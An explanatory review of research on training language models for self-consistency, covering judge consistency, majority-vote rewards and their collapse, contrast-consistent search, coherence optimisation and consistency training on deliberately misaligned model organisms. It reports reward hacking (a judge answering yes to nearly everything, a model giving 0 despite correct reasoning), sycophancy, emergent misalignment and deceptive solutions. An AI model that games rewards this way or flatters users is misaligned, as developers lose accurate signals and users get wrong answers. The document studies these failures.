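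Liao and colleagues then trained two models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-8B, to make their full-set verdicts agree with their separate judgments. Each verdict was yes (the response breaks a rule), no or unsure. The reward was the estimated probability that the verdict matched the one implied by the original model's separate judgments. The models also earned smaller rewards for listing a judgment on every rule and for giving a verdict that agreed with that list.

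On new scenarios, Gemma's rate of inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained model changed 36.4% of its full-set verdicts but still gave a mix of yes, no and unsure. Its average reasoning length rose from 1,600 to about 2,200 tokens (words or parts of words), and it considered individual rules in more depth.

Qwen also became much more consistent, but it changed 81.6% of its full-set verdicts and almost always answered yes, so its verdicts give a developer hardly any information about the response.

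This outcome is unsurprising given the reward. The researchers sampled each of the original model's separate judgments twice. If the model found a violation of one rule both times, a full-set verdict of yes received the full reward of 1. If it found a violation of each of three rules in only one of the two samples, yes still received 1 − (1/2)³ = 0.875. The 57 rules include "Be warm" and "Be concise and conversational", so a response can easily seem to break at least one. A model can therefore learn that yes usually gets a high reward without learning to judge each response.

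Qwen's separate judgments may really have implied yes in almost every scenario. Its answers would then be consistent for a legitimate reason, but the full-set verdict would still be nearly useless for telling good responses from bad ones.

Liao and colleagues anticipated another shortcut, in which the model changes its separate judgments to fit its full-set verdict. If the reward had used the model's current judgments, the model could have been perfectly consistent by answering no to everything. They therefore compared the full-set verdicts with the original model's separate judgments. They also penalised changes to the separate judgments, but not to the full-set verdicts, which they wanted to change. Qwen changed only 10.3% of its separate judgments.

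The researchers added to the pressure by keeping the saved version of each model with the lowest inconsistency on a separate set of scenarios. A model that always answered yes would do well in that comparison whenever most scenarios contained an apparent violation. A similar collapse can occur when a model is rewarded for matching its own most common answer. Gemma's results show that training for consistency doesn't always end this way, but with only two models it is hard to say why one collapsed and the other didn't.

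### Fixed ranking rules

A judge can also have perfectly consistent preferences without considering which option is better. Suppose it always prefers the longer of two options and breaks ties alphabetically. If A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C, so its choices cannot form a cycle. The same is true of any rule that scores each option independently and picks the one with the higher score.

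Such a judge would score 100% on transitive triples, compared with 99.2% for JEV. It would also satisfy weak and strong stochastic transitivity, because it always chooses the same option from a given pair.

In the budget tests, similarly, a model that spends all its money on apples, whatever the prices, gets a perfect CCEI of 1, because wanting only apples would explain every purchase. Some people might reasonably want only apples, but this would be a poor way to buy groceries for a household.

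JevBench includes something close to a fixed ranking rule. Feng built a toy model that uses the case only superficially, scoring each option by how many words it shares with the case, without looking at the other options. It scored 100 on the choice-set dimension, which only three of the real models managed, so a benchmark that tested only the choice set would have ranked it joint first. Its accuracy was just 49.9%. Low scores on representation (58.6) and probability measure (8.6) brought its overall score down to 64.9.

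Preferring longer options is a realistic concern, since Liao and colleagues cite earlier research that found language-model judges are biased by both the length and the order of the options. A transitivity test can sometimes detect order bias, because a judge that prefers whichever option comes first can produce cycles if the evaluator shuffles the order within each pair. But the test can't detect a consistent preference for longer options.

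A judge can become more consistent by using length only to break ties. Suppose it rates three answers about equally good and chooses between each pair at random. Its choices will form a cycle a quarter of the time. If it always chooses the longer answer instead, the cycles disappear. Training that rewards only transitivity would therefore reward counting words as much as learning to compare the answers more carefully.

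## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself

A developer can also reward consistency without writing related questions. The model answers the same question, say, sixteen times, and the developer rewards every answer that matches the most common one. This *majority-vote reward* is the best-studied case of training directly on a consistency score, because it lets developers train on questions that nobody has labelled. It often improves a model at first, sometimes by a lot. But in several experiments the same training later made models worse, and one model ended up giving the same answer to unrelated science problems.

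### One round of training

Zuo and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 as test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL. Reinforcement learning makes a model's rewarded outputs more likely, and "test-time" means that the model can train on the very questions it has to answer. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, ran it as follows:

1. The model answers a question 16 times, writing out its reasoning each time. The answers vary because the model picks its words at random according to their probabilities.
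2. The most common final answer becomes the label.
3. A response earns 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The software updates the model so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely. (Rahman and colleagues used the first eight responses for this step.)

Suppose four of eight responses answer A, three answer B and one answers C. The average reward is 0.5, so the update makes A more likely and B and C less likely, even if B is right. If all eight answered A, every response would earn the average reward and the update would be zero. Once the samples agree, the model stops learning from that question, even when the shared answer is wrong.

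A simplified calculation shows where repeated rounds lead. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.5, the right answer with probability 0.3 and another wrong answer with probability 0.2. Each answer's reward is its own probability, and the update multiplies that probability by the exponential of the reward. The results are 0.5 × e^0.5 = 0.824, 0.3 × e^0.3 = 0.405 and 0.2 × e^0.2 = 0.244. Dividing by their sum, 1.474, gives new probabilities of 0.56, 0.27 and 0.17.

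| Rounds completed | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

After eight rounds the leading answer has more than 99% of the probability. Its lead can only grow, because the most probable answer always has the largest multiplier. If the right answer had started at 0.5, the same process would have raised it to 99% instead.

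TTRL's all-or-nothing reward works faster. If the wrong answer wins the vote, only its probability is multiplied by e, which raises it from 0.50 to 0.73 in one round. But the outcome also depends more on chance, because the vote uses a small sample. With eight samples and ties broken at random, the right answer would win the first vote about 23% of the time, despite starting with a probability of 0.3.

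### The collapse proposition

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) stated this pattern as a proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. If training on a single question rewards only the majority answer, the probability of the model's most probable answer converges to 1. If that answer is wrong, the model ends up earning the full reward for it, which Zhang and colleagues call reward hacking.

The proof tracks the log-probability of y* across updates. Only y* is rewarded, so every update raises its log-probability. A log-probability can't exceed 0, so the sequence must converge. According to the proof, the limit is 0, which corresponds to a probability of 1.

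That last step needs one more argument, since a rising sequence can level off below its upper bound. In the simple setting that Zhang and colleagues analyse, each answer has its own adjustable parameter, and the size of the update depends on how far y*'s probability is from 1. The update shrinks to zero only as that probability approaches 1, so the probability can't level off below 1.

The proposition also assumes that the most probable answer wins every vote, but in a small sample another answer sometimes wins. It also assumes a separate parameter for each answer, while real models use the same parameters for every question, so training on one question changes the answers to others. This can correct the answer to a question where the majority is wrong, but it can also spread one bad answer across many questions.

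### A model that answered 0

Zhang and colleagues warned in 2025 that a model could exploit majority voting by answering "0" to every maths problem. Rahman and colleagues later saw almost exactly this when they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose language model, on 1,024 science problems with the majority-vote reward. Its test results improved at first, then collapsed after 500 updates.

In two published responses from update 846, the model worked out the correct answer but gave 0 as its final answer. One problem asked how to prepare a sucrose solution of a given concentration with 100 g of water, and the model correctly calculated that this takes 68.4 g of sucrose. The other asked for the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against friction that grows with speed, and the model derived the correct formula, τ₀/k. All the sampled responses agreed, so both answers of 0 earned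 the full reward of 1.

The reward depends only on the final answer, which may explain why training left the reasoning intact. A model that reports what it calculates will sometimes give different answers to the same question, because it makes an arithmetic error in one sample and not in another. Always answering 0 removes that risk. Unlike the uniform answerer, this model was certain of its answers, though they too no longer depended on the question.

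Other models in the study failed in similar ways. Rahman and colleagues also tested rewarding a model for *self-certainty*, meaning its confidence about each successive word, instead of for matching a vote.

| Model | Training problems | Majority-vote reward | Self-certainty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Maths | Improved and stayed stable | Collapsed after about 200 updates |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Science | Reward jumped, then test results fell | Collapsed completely |
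| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Maths | Test results fell as the reward rose | Test results fell as the reward rose |

The exception, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, had been trained on an extra trillion words and symbols of mathematical text before the experiment, and it also improved on science problems. It was presumably right more often to begin with, which would have made its majority answers more accurate as training labels.

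Shafayat and colleagues reported both early gains and later collapse in 2025, and several papers now cite them for one or the other. The collapse is easy to miss because it comes late. Most training runs in Rahman and colleagues' study lasted 496 updates, and Qwen2.5-3B collapsed after 500, so a developer who stopped at 496 would probably have reported a success.

### Why wrong votes can still train a model

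The method can improve a model by more than the collapse proposition allows, though it is hard to see how a model could learn from a vote that can only return the answer it already prefers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Zuo and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, the model's single answers were correct more often than its majority answers had been before.

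Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at a whole batch of questions. Training adds up the updates from all the questions in the batch and applies the total once. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, each question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has hardly any effect on its own question, and matters mainly if it pushes the model in the same direction as other wrong labels.

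Whether errors add up or cancel depends on their directions. If 256 questions all push the model the same way, the total push is 256 times as large as a single one. If they push in unrelated directions, most of the effect cancels and the total is about 16 times as large (the square root of 256). The pushes from correct labels share a direction, presumably because getting better at algebra helps with many problems. The pushes from the wrong votes that Wilson and colleagues measured were no more aligned than those from random rewards.

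In the first batch of one training run, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. According to a first-order estimate, the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them, because the effect of the questions with correct majorities outweighed that of the wrong labels.

Wilson and colleagues then tested whether the number of errors or their pattern matters more. They started from correct labels and changed some rewards, either at random or by a rule based on response length. For each version, they estimated the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one. The cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if they point in opposing directions.

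| Source of the wrong rewards | Responses with a wrong reward | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Changes based on length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Changes based on length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

(The estimate of 1.01 is due to sampling error, because a true cosine can't exceed 1.) When a fifth of the rewards were wrong, the model could still learn in the right direction or lose most of the signal, depending only on whether the errors followed a common rule.

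This also suggests what went wrong with Qwen2.5-3B. The model can apply the rule "answer 0" to every question, so labels that reward it all push the model in the same direction and no longer cancel out. The explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody seems to have measured a model's updates during this kind of collapse.

Wilson and colleagues' training runs were too short to test it. They trained one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and report its results after 20 updates. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training, and 13 of those had a correct one afterwards. That is about three times as many as drawing new samples from the unchanged model would produce. The model hadn't trained on these problems, so something it learned from other problems must have carried over.

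Training on correct labels still worked better:

| Accuracy gain on MATH-500 | Majority-vote reward | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |
| Majority of 64 answers | 2.6 points | 9.9 points |

The majority-vote reward achieved about 90% of the improvement in single answers but only about a quarter of the improvement in majority answers. It mostly made the model give its usual answer more reliably. This helps anyone who samples only once, but it adds much less to what the model can work out.

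The majority-vote reward had also started to drift from the accuracy it stood in for. Before training, it was 0.09 higher than the model's accuracy on the training questions. By update 20 the gap had grown to 0.15, while in the run with correct labels it stayed between 0.09 and 0.10. Wilson and colleagues compared nine updates directly and found that the errors were accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The small component these errors shared could matter over hundreds of updates.

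The choice of model is another reason for caution. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models have improved even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so part of the gain may not come from the votes. They also compared the updates on two Llama models and found that the majority-vote updates again pointed in the correct direction on average, but they didn't train those models.

### How early an answer locks in

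Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied when a wrong answer becomes impossible to correct. They trained three models on multiple-choice questions with the majority-vote reward and counted a question as *locked in* once one option reached a probability of 95%. In the runs they continued for 300 updates, 1,792 questions locked in, and no other option ever overtook the leading one.

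The outcome is usually settled well before a question locks in. If two options start close together, the first few votes can put either one ahead by luck, and from then on the reward widens the lead. Hwang and colleagues simulated a question with ten options and two close leaders, using eight samples per vote. The option that started second won 30% of the time. In 90% of the simulations, the last change of leader came long before a typical question locked in.

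They also derived a formula for the runner-up's chances. In the simple case where each option has its own parameter, the runner-up wins if normally distributed noise exceeds its initial deficit, and the noise grows with the square root of the learning rate (the size of each update). Under this formula, cutting the learning rate to a quarter would halve the noise and lower a runner-up's chance from 30% to about 15%. Smaller updates therefore make the result depend more on the model's starting preference and less on luck, which helps if that preference is right but hurts if it is wrong.

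In a real network the options share parameters, and this influences which one wins, regardless of which is correct. When an unpopular option loses a vote, its score falls, and so do the scores of options that the network represents similarly. If one of the two leading options is more closely linked to the losing ones, its score falls further than its rival's, and it can lose a narrow lead. Hwang and colleagues found that a formula without this effect fit real training only if they assumed the updates were 12 to 40 times larger than they were.

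With the effect included, they could predict before training began which option each question would lock into, and their predictions were better than those of a standard statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. A developer could use such a forecast to find questions where luck will decide the outcome, and perhaps take more samples there. But the forecast doesn't indicate which option is correct, so it can't identify the questions heading for a wrong answer.

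Wilson and colleagues, who saw wrong majorities turn into right ones, trained their models differently. They trained for 20 updates on large batches of varied questions and checked for these corrections on problems outside the training set. Hwang and colleagues trained repeatedly on small sets of at most 64 questions until the answers stopped changing. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail when a model is trained repeatedly on the same questions until its errors accumulate. A developer who uses TTRL on the test questions themselves, as its name suggests, is likely to train a model this way.

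Hwang and colleagues studied only single-symbol answers, such as the letter of an option. Their formula doesn't cover models that reason at length first, which can reach the same answer in many ways.

### Rewarding agreement along the way

Several proposed remedies change the reward so that matching the majority is no longer enough. Zhang and colleagues designed one called CoVo, short for "consistency and volatility", which also takes into account the reasoning that leads to each answer. It samples several responses and lists their final answers. Then, at each step of a response, it calculates which of those answers the model assigns the highest probability.

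*Consistency* is the share of steps at which the response's final answer is the most likely one. *Volatility* measures how late in the response another answer was still the most likely. Suppose a response has ten steps. If its final answer is the most likely one at eight of them, and another answer is the most likely for the last time at the third step, its consistency is 0.8 and its volatility is 0.3.

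Consistency and volatility both separate correct responses from incorrect ones well before any training takes place. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, average consistency was 0.82 for correct responses and 0.24 for incorrect ones. On MATH-500, average volatility was 0.27 for correct responses and 0.82 for incorrect ones.

The improvement in accuracy is much smaller:

| Model | TTRL on MATH-500 | CoVo on MATH-500 |
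|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.2% | 78.4% |

With 500 problems, these differences amount to one or two problems per model, which could easily be chance. TTRL's results in the same comparison are close to those of training with correct labels, so they don't show TTRL suffering a collapse that CoVo avoided. The training curves for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct are better evidence for CoVo, because they show its reward continuing to identify correct answers more steadily than majority voting did.

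CoVo should make it harder for a model to drift into answering 0. A response that reaches 68.4 g and then answers 0 would have low consistency, as long as another sample had answered 68.4 g. But if every sample answers 0, there is no other answer to compare with, and each response gets a perfect consistency of 1 and a volatility of 0. A model that settles on 0 at the start of its reasoning would also score well. CoVo may therefore slow a collapse without being able to reverse one that has already happened.

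The way CoVo combines the two quantities has another weakness. Zhang and colleagues treat each response as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle is its volatility. They average the arrows of all responses with the same final answer and use the length of the average as the reward. If the responses are all equally volatile, the arrows point the same way, and the average is as long as if none of them were volatile. Volatility lowers the reward only when it differs between responses, so a model that always switches answers late in its reasoning would lose no reward for it.

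### Rewarding exploration

CoVo includes a bonus for exploration, which rewards reasoning steps that the model considered unlikely. The idea is to keep the samples varied, because a vote among identical answers is uninformative. Zhang and colleagues measured what each part of the reward contributes:

| Accuracy on MATH-500 | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.0% | 63.6% |
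| CoVo with the bonus | 51.2% | 68.2% |
| CoVo without the bonus | 51.6% | 68.0% |
| Bonus alone | 46.2% | 61.8% |

The bonus made almost no difference on these problems, and on its own it left both models slightly worse than before. It did somewhat better on other tests. On one set of 40 competition problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved two more with the bonus than without it. Developers would most want to know whether the bonus prevents a collapse in a long run, but Zhang and colleagues didn't report this.

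CoVo kept a model's reasoning more varied than majority voting (TTRL) did. On maths problems, the entropy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's responses, a measure of their variety, was 0.150 before training, 0.082 after CoVo, 0.065 after TTRL and 0.033 after ordinary training with correct labels. A loss of variety is therefore not specific to majority voting and doesn't by itself mean that a model has collapsed.

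More variety doesn't guarantee better learning. In a separate experiment with correct labels but only eight training problems, Rahman and colleagues found that a Llama model produced more varied reasoning than the Qwen models but generalised less well to new problems. Much of its reasoning didn't support the answers it gave. The models that learned best had the widest variety of reasoning that led to their answers, so a bonus for unlikely steps may encourage the wrong kind of variety.

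### Staying close to the original model

Developers can also limit how far a model moves from its starting point. In the simplified calculation, the wrong answer came to dominate because each round multiplied the latest probabilities. If each round multiplied the *original* probabilities instead, the wrong answer would level off at about 0.59 and the right one at about 0.25. This is equivalent to penalising the model for departing from its original version. It prevents the collapse, but it would also have capped the right answer at about 0.59 if that answer had been in the lead.

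In practice, developers use such a weak penalty that it hardly restrains the model. The penalty has the same weight as the reward in the calculation, but Rahman and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.001. Qwen2.5-3B collapsed despite the penalty. A stronger one might have prevented the collapse, but with the loss of some of the early gains.

Another option is to take the votes from a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training then can't change its own labels, so it gains nothing by answering 0 unless the original model would also have answered 0. However, it learns more slowly. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from a frozen model were almost as accurate as fresh ones but delivered far less of the correct update. Frozen labels also don't offer complete protection, since the Qwen judge that learned to answer yes to nearly everything had trained on the fixed judgments of its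 original version.

Preparing the model before the majority-vote training produced the clearest improvement. Rahman and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on a large collection of mathematical text, then on 43,500 maths problems with worked solutions. The standard version of this model had gained nothing from majority voting, but the prepared version improved substantially. The preparation didn't work if the solutions showed only the final result.

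However, this remedy needs the labels that majority voting was supposed to replace, because Rahman and colleagues kept only worked solutions with correct final answers. Getting those answers is feasible for school and competition maths, but much harder in fields where nobody can check them, which is where developers have most reason to train on agreement. The prepared models also trained for the study's usual 496 updates, and Qwen2.5-3B still looked successful at that point.

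## Consistent answers that are wrong or harmful

A model's answers can depend on the content of every question, never contradict each other and still be wrong. Suppose an evaluator asks twenty unrelated yes/no questions and then the negation of each. A model passes all the negation checks if it answers yes to one question in each pair and no to the other. There are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) ways to do this, and only one gets every answer right.

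Stricter tests of coherence don't solve this problem. A representation theorem guarantees that some set of beliefs and some utility function fit the answers, but Andrews warns that both "could be terrible". He cites a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues, who found that larger language models mostly satisfy the axioms of expected utility but sometimes have unappealing goals.

Training for coherence therefore improves a model only if something else steers it towards the right answers. Some researchers think that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, is enough. Experiments so far suggest that whether it is enough depends on what the model has learned about the subject.

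### Searching for truth with a consistency rule

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to use consistency to find which statements a model internally represents as true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), needs no correct answers. It writes each yes/no question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and records the activations (the numbers inside the network) as the model reads each version. A small classifier called a probe then turns the activations into a probability that the version is true.

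If p⁺ is the probability for the "yes" version and p⁻ the probability for the "no" version, CCS trains the probe to minimise the average of this loss over all questions:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the squared violation of the negation rule. The probe could satisfy this term alone by answering 0.5 every time, so Burns and colleagues added the second term, which penalises low confidence.

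| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss. So a successful probe only sorts the questions into two groups, and someone has to work out which group's answer is "yes". A probe could also reach zero loss by detecting the final word and rating every "yes" version as true. Burns and colleagues try to prevent this by rescaling the activations of the "yes" and "no" versions separately, which removes the average difference between them.

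Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that a probe can also reach zero loss by tracking properties that have nothing to do with truth. For example, a probe could output 1 for the "yes" version of a question and 0 for the "no" version if the question contains the word "banana", and 0 and 1 if it doesn't. The two outputs always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero for every question. The same construction works for any other yes/no property of a question, so minimising the loss does not favour a probe that tracks truth.

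The proof assumes that the probe can compute the property. CCS normally uses a linear probe, which may be unable to do this because it has to give opposite outputs for two versions of the same question. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. In one, they added either "banana" or "shed" at random to questions about whether a film review was positive. The probes often sorted the questions by the added word instead of the review's sentiment. In another, they inserted the opinion of a fictional person called Alice, and the probes tended to detect her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. That feature may be the truth, but a developer would need some correct answers to check.

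### The case for optimising coherence

Coherence can still be a useful training signal if a model already gives good answers under some conditions. Pres and colleagues make this case in a 2026 position paper, *It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency*. According to the summary in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), Pres and colleagues argue that sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong), factual inconsistency and reasoning errors all occur because something in the context pulls the model away from how a helpful assistant would respond.

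For example, suppose a model correctly answers 7 when one user asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, but agrees with another user who suggests 14. Training the model to give the second user the same answer as the first makes it more consistent and more accurate. The method relies on the model giving a better answer when the user doesn't suggest one.

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, produces answers for questions that nobody has labelled. It starts with provisional answers and keeps changing them so that a pretrained model can predict each answer more easily from the others. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, first published in January 2026) reports that ICM has matched training on correct labels and offers a theory of why it works.

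Qiu and colleagues define coherence more broadly than the logical checks do, as the logarithm of the probability that a model, called the *prior*, assigns to a whole set of answers. They calculate this probability by multiplying the probability of the first answer by the probability of the second given the first, and so on.

They illustrate this with two questions about which sauce someone uses, one for burgers and one for fries. The prior gives a 30% chance that the person uses mayonnaise for both. The other 70% is split among four combinations without mayonnaise, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, at 17.5% each. Mayonnaise for both is therefore the most coherent pair of answers, although mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers (35% against 30%) and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries.

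The example also shows that coherent answers can be less accurate on average, even when the prior is exactly right. Answering mayonnaise twice gets an average of 30% of the answers right, while answering mustard and ketchup gets 35%. The coherent pair is more likely to have both answers right, but also more likely to have both wrong.

### Why falsehoods might score badly

The logarithm of an answer's probability also determines how many bits the answer takes to record, which is central to the theory. An answer with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three. The most coherent set of answers is therefore the one that takes the fewest bits to describe under the prior. True answers about a subject tend to follow from a few shared facts, so each one makes the others easier to predict. Unrelated mistakes don't help predict each other, and each adds to the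 length of the description.

Qiu and colleagues tested this on deception. They had GPT-5 write both honest and "incorrect but convincing" solutions to hard maths problems. A far smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, then scored the solutions in groups of about five on related topics. When it judged solutions one at a time, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities. But the honest solutions did more to make each other predictable, so a score based on mutual predictability could separate the two even though the small model couldn't follow the maths.

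This is good evidence against careless lies. However, GPT-5 apparently only had to make each solution convincing, and didn't have to keep its errors consistent across problems. A set of sums that are all one too high also follows a short rule, and it scores lower than the right answers only because the prior favours ordinary addition.

In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues used coherence to improve a model's answers. A small Llama model answered 100 school maths problems, then repeatedly re-answered some of them while shown its answers to others. With the best settings, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Its accuracy on problems outside the set also rose, from about 30% to 40%.

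Accuracy in each run's best round averaged higher, at 45.9%, and that round usually came about halfway through. Picking the best of many noisy results inflates this figure, but accuracy probably also fell in the later rounds. Some runs had collapsed in earlier trials, so Qiu and colleagues had the model produce half of its new answers from the original prompt. Meta reports 44.4% accuracy for the same model with different prompting, so the method may mostly have recovered an ability the model already had.

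### When the prior is wrong

Qiu and colleagues also prove a minimum accuracy for a procedure that balances coherence against the number of labelled questions it gets right. Let B be the number of bits the prior needs to describe the correct answers to all the questions, and let N be the number of labelled questions. With 95% probability, accuracy is at least

1 − √((4B + 11.5) / N)

Under this formula, the guaranteed accuracy depends heavily on the prior. Suppose there are 10,000 questions, 2,000 of them labelled. If the prior typically gives each correct answer a probability of 99.3%, given the correct answers before it, B is about 100 and the guaranteed accuracy is 55%. If the typical probability is 96.6%, B is about 500 and there is no guarantee. Real accuracy could be much higher in both cases, because the formula covers the worst case.

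Qiu and colleagues prove in their main theorem that the best prior for this kind of guarantee is the one closest to the process that generates the correct answers. They suggest using a pretrained model, since it has learned from the largest available sample of text, and recommend one trained on data similar to the task. They acknowledge that maximising a lower bound doesn't make a method the best in practice, and they didn't compare theirs with other methods of the same kind.

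The theorem also doesn't cover optimising coherence without any labels. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that this can work as well because the prior has already absorbed labelled examples in training, but they give only an informal argument for it.

The theory therefore gives a reason to expect coherent falsehoods to score badly only if the prior is sound. If most of the text about a medical myth repeats the myth, a full set of mistaken answers may take fewer bits to describe under the prior than a correct set. Optimising coherence would then replace the model's occasional correct answers with mistaken ones. The same could happen with questions people have written little about, or with a prior fine-tuned to flatter users.

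Another weakness of ICM is that it predicts each answer from all the others, whereas Qiu and colleagues' measure predicts each answer only from those before it. In the sauce example, anyone who uses mayonnaise on one food is certain to use it on the other. Each mayonnaise answer therefore has a probability of 1 given the other, and the pair gets a perfect ICM score. This holds even if only one person in a thousand uses mayonnaise, because ICM ignores how likely either answer is on its own. The order-based measure would penalise the pair by about ten bits. The claims in a conspiracy theory similarly support each other but are improbable as a whole. Qiu and colleagues note that philosophers have raised the same worry about beliefs that justify one another in a circle.

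### Consistency training on misaligned models

Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested what happens when the model is already unsound. They fine-tuned seven open-weight language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to misbehave in one of four ways. Researchers call such models *model organisms*, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. Africa and Mani repeated the training with different random seeds, producing 108 model organisms.

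| Behaviour | What the models learned from | Average rate before consistency training | Runs in which the rate fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Harmless examples of cheating on a task, such as writing code that only passes the given tests | 76.1% | 111 of 175 (63%) |
| Emergent misalignment | Risky financial advice, which led to harmful answers on other subjects | 18.0% | 115 of 160 (72%) |
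| Spurious correlation | Restaurant reviews in which the word "ambiance" went with a positive rating | 40.3% | 86 of 173 (50%) |
| Sycophancy | About 20 maths problems in which the model confirmed a user's correct answer | 77.6% | 43 of 174 (25%) |

(Africa and Mani give a total of 602 runs, but these figures add up to 682. They seem to have counted 80 runs for two of the methods together, when each method had 80.)

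In the sycophancy case, the fine-tuning data contained no wrong answers. The models learned to confirm whatever the user said, and the evaluators then tested them with users who were wrong.

Africa and Mani applied seven kinds of consistency training. Five of them generate new answers from the misaligned model and then fine-tune it on those answers:

- Self-Confidence samples three answers and keeps the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token.
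- Diverse-Decoding produces three answers by different procedures and keeps the one that a separate ranking model prefers.
- Multi-View Consistency asks for the answer directly, with step-by-step reasoning and in a structured format. It keeps the direct answer if at least one of the others agrees with it.
- Self-Refinement has the model revise its own draft.
- Self-Rewarding has the model grade its answer from 0 to 5, then trains on the answer with the grade attached.

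The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one neutral and one with a cue that encourages the bad behaviour, such as a user's wrong answer. Bias-Augmented Consistency Training (BCT) trains the model to respond to the cued prompt as it does to the neutral one. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) trains the model's internal activations on the cued prompt to match those on the neutral one.

The table below gives the average change in the rate of each behaviour, in percentage points, for the models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The last row is a control, explained later.

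| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse-Decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-View Consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-Refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-Rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
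| Greedy self-training (control) | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, had no clear overall effect on the spurious correlation, and usually failed to reduce sycophancy or made it worse. The results varied a lot between runs. Diverse-Decoding lowered reward hacking by an average of 27.7 points, with a standard deviation of 28.6. Africa and Mani therefore relied mainly on the share of runs in which the behaviour decreased.

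That measure is also flawed because it groups runs with no change together with runs in which the behaviour got worse. The significance tests treat the runs as independent, although the methods were applied to the same 108 starting models. The effects on reward hacking and sycophancy clearly go in opposite directions, but the evidence is weaker than the number of runs suggests.

BCT and ACT had the largest effects, possibly because they damaged the models. After this training, the models averaged 25.7% and 28.2% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, where guessing gets 25%. Models from the other five methods averaged about 52%. A model that has lost most of its abilities may also stop cheating on tests, simply because it can't work out how. (The size of the gap is uncertain, since the paper's breakdown by model implies an average of only about 33% for those five methods.)

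### Where the rise in sycophancy came from

Most of the average rise in sycophancy under the five answer-generating methods came from Llama-3.1-8B, a base model without instruction tuning, which became 19.8 points more sycophantic on average. The instruction-tuned version, which had also learned from human feedback, changed by −0.2 points. The average rise across all five models in this size range was 4.1 points, so the four models other than the Llama base model must have averaged about 0.2.

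Africa and Mani conclude that learning from human feedback protects against the effect. That is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from one pair of models. Africa and Mani also warn that some developers train for consistency before using human feedback, when the protection would not yet be in place.

The control, *greedy self-training*, helps to separate the effect of consistency from that of ordinary fine-tuning. The model answers each question once, always picking the most probable next word, then trains on all its answers without scoring or comparing them. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, about as often as with the consistency methods. Much of the improvement may therefore come from training a model on its own outputs, whether or not they are consistent.

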